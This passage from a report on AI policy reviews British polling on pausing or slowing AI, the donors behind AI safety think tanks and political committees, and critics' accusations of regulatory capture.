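| Quinnipiac University | Published after the accord of 29 September 2026; Americans | Pause, slow down, keep the present pace or speed up? | 30%, 47%, 14%, 5% |

News organisations mostly asked about slowing or pausing AI in their polls. The highest support for a prohibition was reported by an organisation that campaigns for one and by a progressive pollster. That does not make the answers false, but legislators should expect support to fall once opponents describe the drawbacks.

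### British opinion

British polls show a similar preference for caution. In an Opinium survey for LBC in September 2026, 37 per cent of adults wanted to pause the most powerful AI systems until stronger safeguards were in place, and another 18 per cent wanted to stop their development altogether (LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*). Public First put its pause question to more than 2,000 people in each of six countries, including Britain, and 45 to 51 per cent chose a pause, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

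In a YouGov poll that The National reported in September, 61 per cent of Britons supported slowing AI development. One in three named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. But four in five doubted that governments could regulate the industry effectively. The public therefore supports the aims of Burnham's compact but has little confidence that he can achieve them.

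Support for regulation does not depend on fear of extinction. Researchers at King's College London found in 2026 that two-thirds of the British public wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that most respondents were worried about jobs.

Think tanks also use polls to support their own arguments. The Tony Blair Institute and Ipsos surveyed 3,727 British adults in 2025 and found that 39 per cent saw AI as a risk to the economy, while 20 per cent saw it as an opportunity. The institute treated the public's distrust as an obstacle to growth, and recommended safety testing, AI training for everyone and better communication of the benefits (The Independent's *Starmer’s AI push at risk from public scepticism, think tank warns*). A campaign group might have used the same figures to demand a slowdown.

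### Who pays for the research

Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, also created the Special Competitive Studies Project, Gallup's partner. A few wealthy people appear repeatedly in this field, often as both donors and participants in the debate.

The largest donor to the think tanks behind these reports is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the money for Coefficient Giving, a funder with close ties to effective altruism that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its published grants include money for the Center for AI Safety, RAND, MIRI, the Institute for Progress and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. RAND also gets much of its income from the American government.

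The Future of Life Institute discloses that Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021. Elon Musk had given it $10 million in 2015. Buterin, who proposed the list of alarming events as a compromise over AI 2040, also gave MIRI several million dollars.

Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, is the Tony Blair Institute's main donor. In September 2025 an investigation by Lighthouse Reports and the New Statesman found that he had given or pledged at least £257 million since 2021. Oracle sells cloud computing and databases to governments, so it could profit if ministers followed the institute's advice to share data between departments and build AI into their work.

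Brookings names Google, Meta and Microsoft among its donors. Policy Exchange, the Adam Smith Institute and the Institute of Economic Affairs do not publish full donor lists, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them takes money from AI companies.

Companies and investors also pay for election campaigns. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It opened in August 2025 to support candidates who want light national rules on AI instead of separate state laws, and said it had raised about $125 million by the end of that year. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Meta set up committees of its own. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger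 safeguards. (It has no connection with the British pollster.)

### Accusations of capture

Critics accuse the safety organisations of using philanthropic money to take over AI policy. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Some critics said that the fellows shifted attention from present harms to distant catastrophes, and that strict licensing would protect the leading companies from competition. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

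RAND's work for the Biden administration is the strongest evidence for the critics. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Politico reported that RAND employees had helped draft the order, in a year when RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biological threats. RAND's role in the order comes closer to passing the fourth test than any of the later plans. RAND defended its independence, and helping officials who ask for advice is a normal part of its work. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

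The case shows that the money paid for access and expertise, but not that it changed anyone's conclusions, because donors usually choose people who already agree with them. Organisations that received Open Philanthropy grants also disagree in public, as they did over MAIM. They all believe that very powerful AI deserves serious study, so the donor may have the most influence over which questions researchers ask.

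Sacks's charge has some basis, since regulation often favours established companies, and it is more reasonable when a leading company helps write the rules. It applies poorly to the campaign to ban superintelligence. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban, and led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. A ban would probably reduce the value of that investment.

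Critics of the Tony Blair Institute say it promotes the interests of its largest donor, Larry Ellison. Former employees told the 2025 investigation that the institute had acted partly as a sales operation for Oracle when it advised governments. The institute rejected the accusation. Blair was enthusiastic about technology in government before Ellison's large gifts, and pushed for national identity cards as prime minister, so the money may not have changed his mind. But it paid for a much larger organisation to spread his ideas, and ministers who take the institute's advice on data systems should know that Oracle could benefit.

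The super PAC's supporters say that different rules in 50 states would burden small companies and help China, and that argument could be right regardless of who funds it. But there is stronger evidence of influence by industry than by most think tanks. In Britain, ministers held hundreds of meetings with the AI industry and its allies for every one with ControlAI, though meetings alone don't prove that ministers did what the companies wanted. In the United States, company leaders signed an accord that lets them hire their own auditors and that, according to Townhall, was developed with industry's input. The accord is an actual policy, and its terms suited the companies better than a law would have.

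Voters suspect the companies more than anyone else in the debate. Tavern Research surveyed 2,257 likely voters for the campaign group Demand Progress in late 2025 and found that 81 per cent of Democrats and 74 per cent of Republicans thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy (Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*). Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults in July, found that 43 per cent thought rules drafted by the industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9 per cent mainly to protect the public. That suspicion applies to Amodei's proposals for pacing as much as to the super PAC's campaign against state laws.
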